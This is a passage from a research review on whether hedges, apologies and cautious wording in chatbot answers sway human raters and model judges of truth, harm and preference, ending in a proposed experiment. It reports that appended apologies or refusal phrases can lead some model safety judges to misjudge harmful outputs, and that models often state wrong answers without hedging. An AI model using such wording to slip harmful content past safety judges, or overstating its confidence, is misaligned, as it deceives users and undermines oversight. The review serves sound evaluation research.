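All of this evidence comes from model judges, so it doesn't show whether people are affected in the same way. The cleanest human experiment would repeat Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's first test, which their own annotators didn't take, and have people score the harmfulness of the same answer with and without an apology. In Zhou, Ye and colleagues' experiment, two people checked whether the added text had changed the content, but the experiment didn't test whether that text could fool people.

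The closest large body of human evidence is observational. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the public PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 crowdworkers rated 29,347 answers from 21 models in late 2023. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's ratings of cautious and less cautious answers to the same prompt.

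They counted the caution phrases in each answer and, separately, the phrases that signal a refusal or an AI disclaimer. An increase of one standard deviation in caution phrases went with a score 0.05 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way. The same increase in refusal or disclaimer phrases went with a score 2.14 points lower, and a similar increase in length went with a score 5.56 points higher.

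These ratings measure how much people liked an answer, so they don't directly test whether caution passes for safety. But participants also rated the safety of their favorite answer in each conversation, and caution phrases had practically no link with those ratings either (standardized association of −0.01, where 0 means none). If people generally took careful wording as a sign of safety, the link should have been positive.

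This result has several limitations. Participants rated the safety only of answers they had already chosen, and gave them 85 out of 100 on average, which leaves little room for caution to raise the score. The phrase counts are crude, and nobody checked them against human judgments of how cautious an answer was. More importantly, participants were chatting about their values, controversial topics or whatever they liked, not trying to extract dangerous instructions, so the answers probably contained little harm for caution to disguise. The result is good evidence that careful wording doesn't make ordinary answers seem safer, but weak evidence about its effect on harmful ones.

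Research on disclaimers shown outside an AI's answer is mixed. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reviews earlier work in which labelling text as AI-generated did not consistently change how toxic people found it, though other studies found that disclaimers made users more cautious. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a real personal dispute for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable. Some participants saw a banner warning that the chatbot tended to agree with users.

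The warnings changed how participants saw the chatbot, but not how right they felt about the dispute or how willing they were to make amends. This is only indirect evidence about disclaimers that a model writes itself, because the warnings appeared in a banner outside the answer. But it shows that people can revise their opinion of a chatbot without becoming any harder to sway, which a survey question about whether a chatbot seems safe could fail to detect.

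### Seeming competent and seeming honest

The courtroom experiments found that hedges can make a speaker look less competent, but hedges might also make a speaker look more honest. If so, a rater could mark an answer down for quality while being more willing to assume it is safe. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes an experiment in which three master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark tested both impressions.

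The students had 24 people answer 20 yes/no trivia questions with help from a chatbot. It answered in four styles, expressing either certainty or doubt and calling itself either "I" or "the system". Participants could also look at what they believed was Google's top search result. After every five questions, they rated the chatbot's competence, integrity and benevolence on a five-point scale.

Participants rated the chatbot as more competent because it sounded more certain. Both confident styles scored 3.40 for competence, against 2.75 for first-person doubt. The participants had no good basis for this judgment, since the chatbot had a 50% chance of giving a wrong answer on every question, whichever style it used.

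Chatbots that expressed doubt in the first person scored significantly higher for integrity (3.52) than those that attributed it to "the system" (3.03). But neither style differed significantly from the confident ones, so the experiment doesn't show that expressing doubt makes a chatbot seem more honest. In interviews, some participants described admissions of uncertainty as honest, while others dismissed an answer as soon as they read "I think".

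Seeming honest didn't lead people to rely on the chatbot, either. Participants named Google as their main source more often when the chatbot expressed doubt in the first person than when it spoke confidently as "the system". This counts against the second view, at least if that view assumes that people who find a chatbot honest will also trust its content. However, the experiment was small, and participants judged only trivia answers, so it didn't test whether they would overlook harmful content.

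### Apologies after a mistake

An apology can also follow an error, as in the apologetic version of the drain-cleaning advice. The worry then is that it restores trust the chatbot hasn't earned. Research on apologies from chatbots and robots mostly measures whether people like the machine, rather than whether they trust it too much.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues had 162 people read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, objected. The mistake was either a wrong reservation time, an invented citation or a sexist career suggestion. Participants then chose between two replies. Each reply contained one of three kinds of apology:

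| Apology | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Rote | "I'm sorry" and nothing more |
| Explanatory | "I'm sorry" and the cause of the mistake |
| Empathic | "I'm so sorry" and the effect on the user |

Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least. When the chatbot had made a sexist suggestion, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because the explanation (that the chatbot's training data contained biases) sounded to some like an excuse. When it had invented a citation, none of the differences between the three apologies was statistically reliable.

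Every reply corrected the mistake in the same way, whichever apology came first, so none of these choices could be wrong. Every reply also included an apology, so the experiment can't show whether apologizing helps at all. Among the reasons participants gave for choosing an explanatory apology, about 5% mentioned that the chatbot seemed able to correct itself, and a similar share mentioned that it seemed more trustworthy. These beliefs about the chatbot's ability could be false, because a chatbot can explain an error fluently and make it again in the next answer.

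Earlier studies suggest that apologies improve a machine's likeability more than its perceived ability. *AI Apology*, a review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), distinguishes trust based on a system's ability and integrity from trust based on its apparent good will. It cites a 2017 study by Engelhardt and Hansson in which an apology restored the machine's likeability but only part of its perceived intelligence. In robot research reviewed by Ashktorab and colleagues, people found robots that apologized more likeable, but saw them as more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error.

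Hill, Owen and Hough (2026), in *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes*, summarize an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which emotional, apologetic responses to errors increased users' trust and reduced their frustration. Explanations and guidance improved users' understanding and their confidence about completing later tasks, but could feel cold on their own. Combining the two approaches worked best.

Trusting a system again after it apologizes is a mistake only if the system keeps making errors, so trust ratings collected right after an apology can't show whether the apology misled anyone. To test that, researchers would have to let the system err again and compare how many of the later errors people caught with and without the apology. If apologies mainly make a machine more likeable, they are a more obvious threat to preference votes than to safety labels, since people can vote for an answer just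 because they like it.

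## The view that hedges help people judge

On the third view, a hedge is information, and it is sensible for people to become warier when they read one. If a model hedges mostly when it is likely to be wrong, a reader who can't check everything knows what to check first. If it hedges correct answers and states false ones plainly, the developer should change when the model hedges. Teaching people to ignore hedges would only make errors harder to find.

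This view is consistent with most of the evidence that people rate hedged answers lower, since doing so is sensible wherever hedged answers tend to be wrong more often. The view is harder to apply to safety judgments, because hedges usually concern whether an answer is correct. In the experiments on this view, users and mock jurors judged correctness or credibility rather than safety.

### Witnesses who turn out to be wrong

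In the courtroom experiments described earlier, listeners thought less of a hesitant witness, but they never learned whether the witness was right. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested what happens when people do find out. Jarrett describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007).

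In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness got a detail wrong, saying that a thief had left a room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one when the testimony had no error, but less credible when it did. An unsure prosecution witness who made the error was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a certain witness who made none.

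In the second study, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unsure witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this by saying that people rely on the confidence heuristic only when they have no other information. Once people have evidence of how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy, they use that instead.

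Raters seldom get such evidence. They often don't know which model wrote an answer, and they rarely find out which confident answers were false. The same person might therefore mark down a model's hedges in a three-minute rating task but come to value them after using the model for a month.

### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by having 404 online workers answer eight difficult yes/no medical questions using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, half of which were wrong. The researchers had adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot.

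One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, the researchers added a hedge to the start of half the answers, chosen at random, and left the rest of each answer unchanged. One of these two groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
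|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and their confidence, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, none statistically significant. The improvement in accuracy came almost entirely from questions the AI got wrong, although people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI.

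Surprisingly, random hedges helped even though they gave no information about which answers were wrong. Signal detection theory may help explain why. If rejecting the AI's answer counts as flagging it, the published averages imply a d′, or ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, of about 0.76 for the group without hedges and 1.24 for the group with first-person hedges. But within the first-person group, d′ was about 1.3 for both hedged and plain answers. Only the threshold for rejecting an answer differed, with c at about 0.8 for plain answers and 0.6 for hedged ones.

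A hedge made people more likely to reject the answer it accompanied, whether that answer was right or wrong. Yet people who saw some hedges seem to have judged the answers better overall, perhaps because they checked more. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. These figures are a rough calculation from an exploratory analysis with wide margins of error, but they suggest that the hedges worked mainly as reminders to check.

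The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges, although the two groups found the system about equally trustworthy. A developer who chose between the versions by asking users which they wanted to use might have dropped the one that led to better answers. This is probably the best argument for the third view, because it shows that a cue can help people even if they don't like it.

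### Learning what a model's hedges mean

People can also learn from experience how far to trust a model's wording. In Zhou and colleagues' game about capital cities, players learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had made the right choice. When the wording perfectly matched whether the answers were correct, players in the early rounds relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of the hedged ones. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% and about 1%.

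The researchers then gave two new groups of 25 people an AI that worded five of its first 20 answers misleadingly. It put strengtheners on wrong answers for one group and hedges on right answers for the other. It worded the remaining 30 answers accurately.

| Misleading wording in the early rounds | Correct choices, early rounds | Correct choices, later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners on wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
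| Hedges on right answers | 66% | 98% |

Unwarranted hedges hurt players more at first, but those players recovered completely once the wording became accurate. Players who had seen unwarranted confidence did not recover completely, and they relied on hedged answers slightly more often than people in the earlier test without feedback (9% versus 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Like the mock jurors, they seem to have trusted the source less because of its false confidence, but they also became worse at interpreting its hedges. If this also happens outside the game, a model that overclaims now could make people less able to benefit from better hedging later.

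The game tested hedging under unusually favorable conditions. No real model's wording separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and few raters get feedback after every judgment. The researchers also excluded the 20% of participants with the lowest scores, to remove people who weren't trying, so the 97% accuracy with well-matched wording probably overstates how well people in general would do.

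### What models know and what people think they know

Hedging can improve only if a model has some indication of when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that models often have this indication, but that people can't detect it in what the models write. They measured a model's internal confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. Across the main experiments, 301 participants read answers and explanations without seeing that probability, then estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

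To compare the two, the researchers used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short-answer trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

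The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but people who read the default explanations did so only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", at three different lengths. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should. It also rose with length, although length was no guide to accuracy here. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of certainty, a difference too small to matter. A rater may therefore make a worse mistake by being impressed by a long answer than by reacting to a hedge.

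Asking a model to sound unsure could also make its explanation worse. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together, but the "not sure" version of its explanation wrongly added that they might not be moving in the same direction. A reader who became less confident after reading this would be reacting to the error as well as the hedge. The shortest explanations avoided the problem because they gave no reasons.

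To estimate the benefit of accurate hedging, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people made better calibrated estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that developers could train models to give explanations of this kind. But the result is a simulation. No participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so the effect of using one over time remains untested here.

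Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the AI's answers, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge could show them that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one.

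Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their answers. A rater with time and access to sources can use a hedge to decide what to check, but a rater without them can only lower the score of an answer that may well be correct.

### The cost of hedging a right answer

Hedges can also make people too reluctant to accept the truth. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people judge 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions. Participants set a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100, read an AI response, and set the slider again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the AI's position:

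belief shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

Here a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it. The average shift was 15.6 points when the response was neutral, 13.2 when it was emphatically confident and 10.6 when it was hedged. Neutral wording was also the most persuasive in the courtroom experiments. People moved away from the AI's position more often after a hedged response (22.7% of the time) than after a neutral one (17.6%).

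Weaker persuasion is good when the AI is wrong, but the factual claims it made in this experiment were always right, so hedging them could only make people less likely to believe something true. The published averages combine facts and opinions, so they don't show exactly how large this effect was, but they do show why it matters which claims a model hedges.

### Do models hedge at the right times?

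Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence:

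confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / new answers)

They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge, such as "perhaps". This test was lenient because a model could pass even if it used "perhaps" differently from people, as long as it used the word consistently.

The models used hedges fairly consistently within one set of questions but less so across sets. Predicting GPT-5's confidence in new sentences from each hedge's average confidence gave an average error of 0.11 on the same kind of question and 0.26 on a different kind, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different hedges also tended to go with similar levels of confidence, so "perhaps" might signal little more doubt than "I think".

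Liu and Cohan's results show that whether a sentence contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it contains. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, and for Qwen3-32B the correlation between rankings was 0.88. But the rankings included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the correlation for Qwen3-32B fell to 0.27, and it fell for most other models too.

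This test measured whether hedges matched a model's confidence, not whether they matched the facts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as fully confident. But Liu and Cohan found that hedges associated with lower confidence tended to appear more often in incorrect answers.

Even if a model hedged consistently, people would have trouble interpreting its hedges. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. People also take it to mean a higher chance when the outcome is more serious. They hedge to be polite or to avoid blame as well as to express doubt, and since language models learn from text that people wrote, some of the models' hedges may have little to do with uncertainty.

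Hedges can be useful even when models hedge poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the older models' hedged answers were right only 32% of the time. Under the scoring in their game, someone who relied on 100 of these answers would lose 36 points, so looking them up would be the right decision. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, and relying on 100 of them would gain 6 points. However, the strengtheners would make people far more confident than that success rate justifies.

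Missing hedges may be a bigger problem than badly chosen ones. When Zhou and colleagues asked the questions without telling the models to express uncertainty or explain their reasoning, only 5% of answers contained a hedge or a strengthener. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Even if all those hedges were on wrong answers, almost nine in ten of its wrong answers had no hedge.

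The third view is therefore right that part of the problem lies in the models, and developers could reduce it by rewarding calibration in training. For the hedges that raters see now, the evidence gives them reason to be somewhat warier of a hedged answer, but little reason to treat "perhaps" as much worse than "I think", and no reason to assume that an unhedged answer is correct.

### Chatbots that always hedge

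A chatbot that hedges every answer gives no clue about which answers are wrong, but its hedges could still serve as a general warning. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with people learning science and technology subjects in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. The researchers concluded that chatbots need more credible signals of uncertainty, and that learners need help to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot. In the same study, a less wordy chatbot made logical errors easier for learners to notice.

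Kim and colleagues' results suggest that indiscriminate hedging makes people more accurate only when the AI is wrong often enough. In the group shown first-person hedges, people were about 4 points less accurate on hedged answers than on plain ones when the AI was right, and about 8 points more accurate when it was wrong. If every mistake matters equally, adding such hedges at random helps only while the AI is right less than about 70% of the time, or about 57% for impersonal hedges. The AI in that experiment was right only half the time, which favored hedging. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the hedges would make them less accurate overall.

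Hedging a wrong answer doesn't always help, either. In a small 2026 experiment from Hanoi, people answered four-option questions after reading a hesitant AI response that pointed to a wrong option. They were no more accurate than a comparison group, and if anything slightly less. The researchers suggest that the hesitation may have come across as humility and made the AI more persuasive, but they didn't test this. They also point out that Kim and colleagues used yes/no questions, which could explain the difference instead. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question leaves only the right one, while rejecting one of four options still leaves three to choose from.

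## Do the findings hold for human safety raters?

Hedging could lower raters' scores for correctness but raise their scores for safety, if they mistake a cautious tone for safe advice. For example, someone who reads hedged advice to clear a drain with bleach and vinegar may think it less likely to work than the same advice stated plainly, but also less dangerous.

Different judges produced the two halves of this reversal. The crowdworkers and users who reacted badly to hedges were judging truth, quality or usefulness, while the judges that favored apologies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety experiment were language models. No experiment described so far had people judge both the truth and the harm of the same answer in different wordings.

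Expressing doubt could also lower an answer's safety rating if, as Hosking and colleagues suspected, a rater's overall opinion of an answer influences every label. Ratings of AI-generated images show signs of this. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,372 comments from 637 people who had rated such images for harm. Raters often cited poor image quality, distortions, or a mismatch between the picture and the prompt as part of the harm. But the comments don't show how much these flaws changed the scores, and the finding may not apply to hedged text, since a distorted face can be disturbing in itself and a word like "perhaps" is not.

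### How a safety rater's job differs

Human safety ratings may partly reflect judgments about truth. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a public collection of safety judgments on chatbot replies, including 350 conversations that 123 people each rated. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces the question that raters answered about another 990 conversations. They judged whether the last reply was unsafe for any reason, including "any kind of misinformation", violence or bias. A rater could call a hedged claim unsafe because they doubted it, or call a false claim safe because they thought the hedge excused it. A single yes or no wouldn't reveal the rater's reasoning.

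Paid raters also repeat the task far more often than most experimental participants. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, since the approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers missed more bugs.

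*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports a similar drift among three people labelling texts for sentiment. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 over successive batches, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. The trend was clear for only two of the three. Neither group was judging safety, and it is unclear how fatigue would change the effect of a hedge. Tired raters might rely on tone instead of reading closely, or they might stop noticing tone.

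If working conditions make raters rely on tone, hiring more raters won't necessarily help. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that individual lapses tend to average out over many labels, but a shift in one direction, such as a tight deadline leading everyone to favor careful-sounding answers, would remain in the average. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference rating.

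Another difference is that many raters compare two outputs instead of judging one. If the contents are equally good, raters may have only the wording to choose by.

### Model judges and assertive answers

Datta and Baitalik (2026) show how much this can matter in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, a student workshop paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference. For 320 short factual questions, they wrote correct and incorrect answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each answer had an assertive version and a version with a hedge such as "I think" or "probably". GPT-4o mini was given the reference answer and judged the answers singly and in pairs.

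When it judged them singly, it accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. In pairs, it had to pick the more correct answer or declare a tie:

| Pair | Chose assertive | Chose hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer correct, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never chose an assertive wrong answer over a correct one, but when both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one in nearly every pair. It could have declared a tie, as it did for most pairs of wrong answers.

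Datta and Baitalik warn against generalising this result beyond their task and procedure, and they don't claim a universal bias against hedging. They tested one model with one prompt on short, templated answers and had no human ratings for comparison. The assertive version may also have won because it looked more like the brief reference answer.

Their pilot also shows that badly written hedges can make a judge look biased. In 80 items based on five questions, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones, even when it judged each answer on its own. Some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous, and the gap disappeared once the researchers rewrote the templates and enlarged the test.

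Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, did find a large penalty when models judged answers one at a time. They added hedges and strengtheners to answers to trivia and search questions, then asked five model judges whether each answer matched a reference. The table shows results for three of the judges on answers originally written by GPT-4. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, counting each rejected wrong answer as a hit.

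| Judge and wording | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 5.0% | 46.8% | 1.56 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, hedged | 52.2% | 87.2% | 1.08 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 7.3% | 82.1% | 2.37 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o, hedged | 26.3% | 88.6% | 1.84 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain | 13.5% | 91.7% | 2.49 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, hedged | 11.5% | 88.5% | 2.40 | 0.00 |

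Hedges made Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o much more inclined to reject an answer, and apparently somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed. Only 156 of the answers were wrong, so the estimates of d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong, are rough. Lee and colleagues used some stronger hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which may explain part of the difference from Datta and Baitalik's result. The two studies also used different models as judges.

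Lee and colleagues then gave a similar task to nine people. Three judged 100 plain answers, three the same answers with strengtheners, and three the same answers with hedges. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, which rules out a penalty anywhere near Llama 3 8B's. With so few judgments, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of about five points. People agreed with each other less about hedged answers than plain ones (average kappa 0.68 versus 0.79).

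Lee and colleagues' reassuring result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people chose hedged texts less often in preference datasets. The reference answers may explain the difference, because people who can see the right answer don't need to take "I'm not sure" as a hint. Safety raters have a guideline but usually no answer key, so the result may not carry over to their work. It does show that a model judge's reaction to hedges is a poor predictor of a person's.

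### Why agreement with human labels isn't enough

Researchers often justify using a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which studies the safety of models that work with images and tools, reports that GPT-5.2 and human annotators agreed on 97 of 100 responses. The researchers concluded that GPT-5.2 could reliably stand in for human safety evaluation in their setting.

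That check helps estimate how often the judge errs on responses like those 100, but it can't identify what influences its verdicts, as the apology experiments showed. In Zhou, Ye and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict on 94.2% of unaltered outputs, yet the added apology and refusal often caused GPT-4o mini to misjudge outputs and almost never caused Claude Haiku 4.5 to do so.

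Agreement also doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are stable. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta challenged nine recent models about their verdicts on safety, toxicity and other matters. Repeating or trivially altering the request changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model, but scripted objections changed 25% to 71%, mostly for the worse. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the researchers selected difficult items. A user's objection also puts a different kind of pressure on a judge than a hedge in the output does.

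The human labels may also contain the bias. If annotators overrate the safety of apologetic answers, a judge that does the same will agree with them more often than a judge that scores only harm. Agreement among the annotators wouldn't reveal the bias if they all shared it.

### How stable are human harm labels?

Harm labels can change with the choice of raters. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of 150 prompts with 100 harm ratings each. Its creators deliberately included prompts that people were likely to disagree about, and the raters judged users' requests rather than models' answers. For each rater and each topic, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated:

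inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the topic / expected variance in random sets of the rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same topic similarly. The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict on whether it was harmful. They report that removing the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

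The headline figure may be too high. In an appendix, the researchers report 17 flipped prompts when they used only the more consistent half of the raters and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is about 11%, while the two counts together come to nearly 19%. The headline figure may therefore combine both comparisons, although the researchers could also have used fewer than 150 prompts.

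It also isn't clear that the filtered labels are better. Consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so filtering makes the labels stricter. But *PluriHarms* contains both mild and severe requests, and a rater who carefully distinguishes between them within a topic will look inconsistent by this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

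Their data also contain some of the closest evidence that wording can shift average human harm ratings. They considered two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls equivalent, but the same 91 people gave them average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. The higher-scoring request mentioned "ignoring alarms", while the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. In two other pairs they considered equivalent, the averages differed by about one point or less. None of these wordings was a hedge or an apology, but the reactor pair shows that an alarming phrase might affect human ratings even when the request is much the same.

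Labels on model outputs can also be unstable, and many can change even when the totals stay about the same. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, researchers labelled 400 items a second time as harmful, unhelpful or acceptable. The number of harmful labels rose only from 162 to 170, but agreement on individual items was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50.

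Different groups also disagree about harm. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024), in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, had 630 people rate about 1,000 AI-generated images from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). Women gave an average score of 1.08 and men 0.85. Black raters averaged 1.20 and white raters 0.77. Agreement within groups was low too, averaging 0.25 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

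Rastogi and colleagues also compared these raters with experts trained on specific safety policies. The experts passed many images that the other raters considered biased, but saw violence in many that the others thought harmless. In an earlier dataset of text conversations, experts were more likely than the diverse raters to answer "unsafe". Training therefore changes what people count as harm, though not always in the same direction, so results from untrained crowdworkers may not hold for trained safety raters. An experiment on wording also needs to compare each rater's judgments with and without the hedge, because a difference between groups of raters could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the hedge.

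### An experiment that could decide between the views

The experiment would need a set of answers whose truth and harm vary separately. Working instructions for a weapon are correct and harmful, the bleach advice is wrong and harmful, and harmless answers can likewise be right or wrong. Each answer would appear in four wordings with the same content:

- **Plain**, with a neutral opening so that it is as long as the others.
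- **Hedged**, with "I'm not sure, but" before the answer.
- **Apologetic**, with a sentence such as "I'm sorry to have kept you waiting", which expresses regret without claiming to refuse.
- **Hesitant**, with "wait, let me reconsider" followed by the same answer.

Each trained rater would see all four wordings but each answer only once, except for a few exact repeats to measure how often raters change their minds when the wording stays the same. One group would judge whether answers are true, another whether they are harmful, and a third which of two answers is better. Using separate groups would keep a rater's opinion about truth from affecting the harm rating. Half the harm raters would follow a guideline to judge only what the answer contains, and the other half would judge its likely consequences.

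*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) provides a template for the analysis. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, then calculated discriminability (d′) and response bias (c) from the models' refusals. c was 0.30 under instructions to refuse and 0.55 under instructions to answer directly, and every model shifted in the same direction. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent (the clearest was 2.46 against 2.25). The stricter instructions therefore mostly made the models more likely to refuse safe and unsafe requests alike.

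A manageable study of human raters could have 100 people each judge 80 answers for harm, giving 1,000 judgments of harmful answers and 1,000 of harmless ones for each wording. If raters caught 80% of harmful plain answers and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, and all judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.1 for a change in c and 0.2 for a change in d′. A rise of 0.1 in c would mean catching about 77% of the harmful answers instead of 80%. Judgments by the same person are related, so a careful study might need more raters.

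The three views predict different results:

| View | Truth | Harm | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mark hedged answers down | c falls, so raters reject more correct hedged answers | No clear prediction | Plain answers beat hedged ones |
| Apology and caution pass for safety | No clear prediction | c rises, so raters miss more harmful answers | No clear prediction |
| Hedges help people judge | d′ rises when hedges fall mostly on wrong answers | No change when raters judge content alone | No clear prediction |

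Testing the third view requires two extra groups, because hedges that appear equally often on right and wrong answers give raters no information about which answers are right. One group would see hedges mostly on wrong answers, and the other would see the same answers without hedges. If d′ for truth were higher in the group with hedges, the hedges would have helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones.

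If c fell for truth and rose for harm, that would confirm the reversal, and the same phrase could lead a developer to reject good answers and let through dangerous ones. If c fell for both, hedges would instead be giving raters a worse impression of everything. The two guidelines would help to interpret a rise in c for harm. If the rise appeared only among raters judging consequences, and only for advice that would hurt the user, they may have reasoned sensibly that a warned user would check first. If it also appeared for weapon instructions, or among raters told to judge content alone, it would be much stronger evidence that raters mistake caution for safety.

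## Does visible hesitation lead people to check or to trust?

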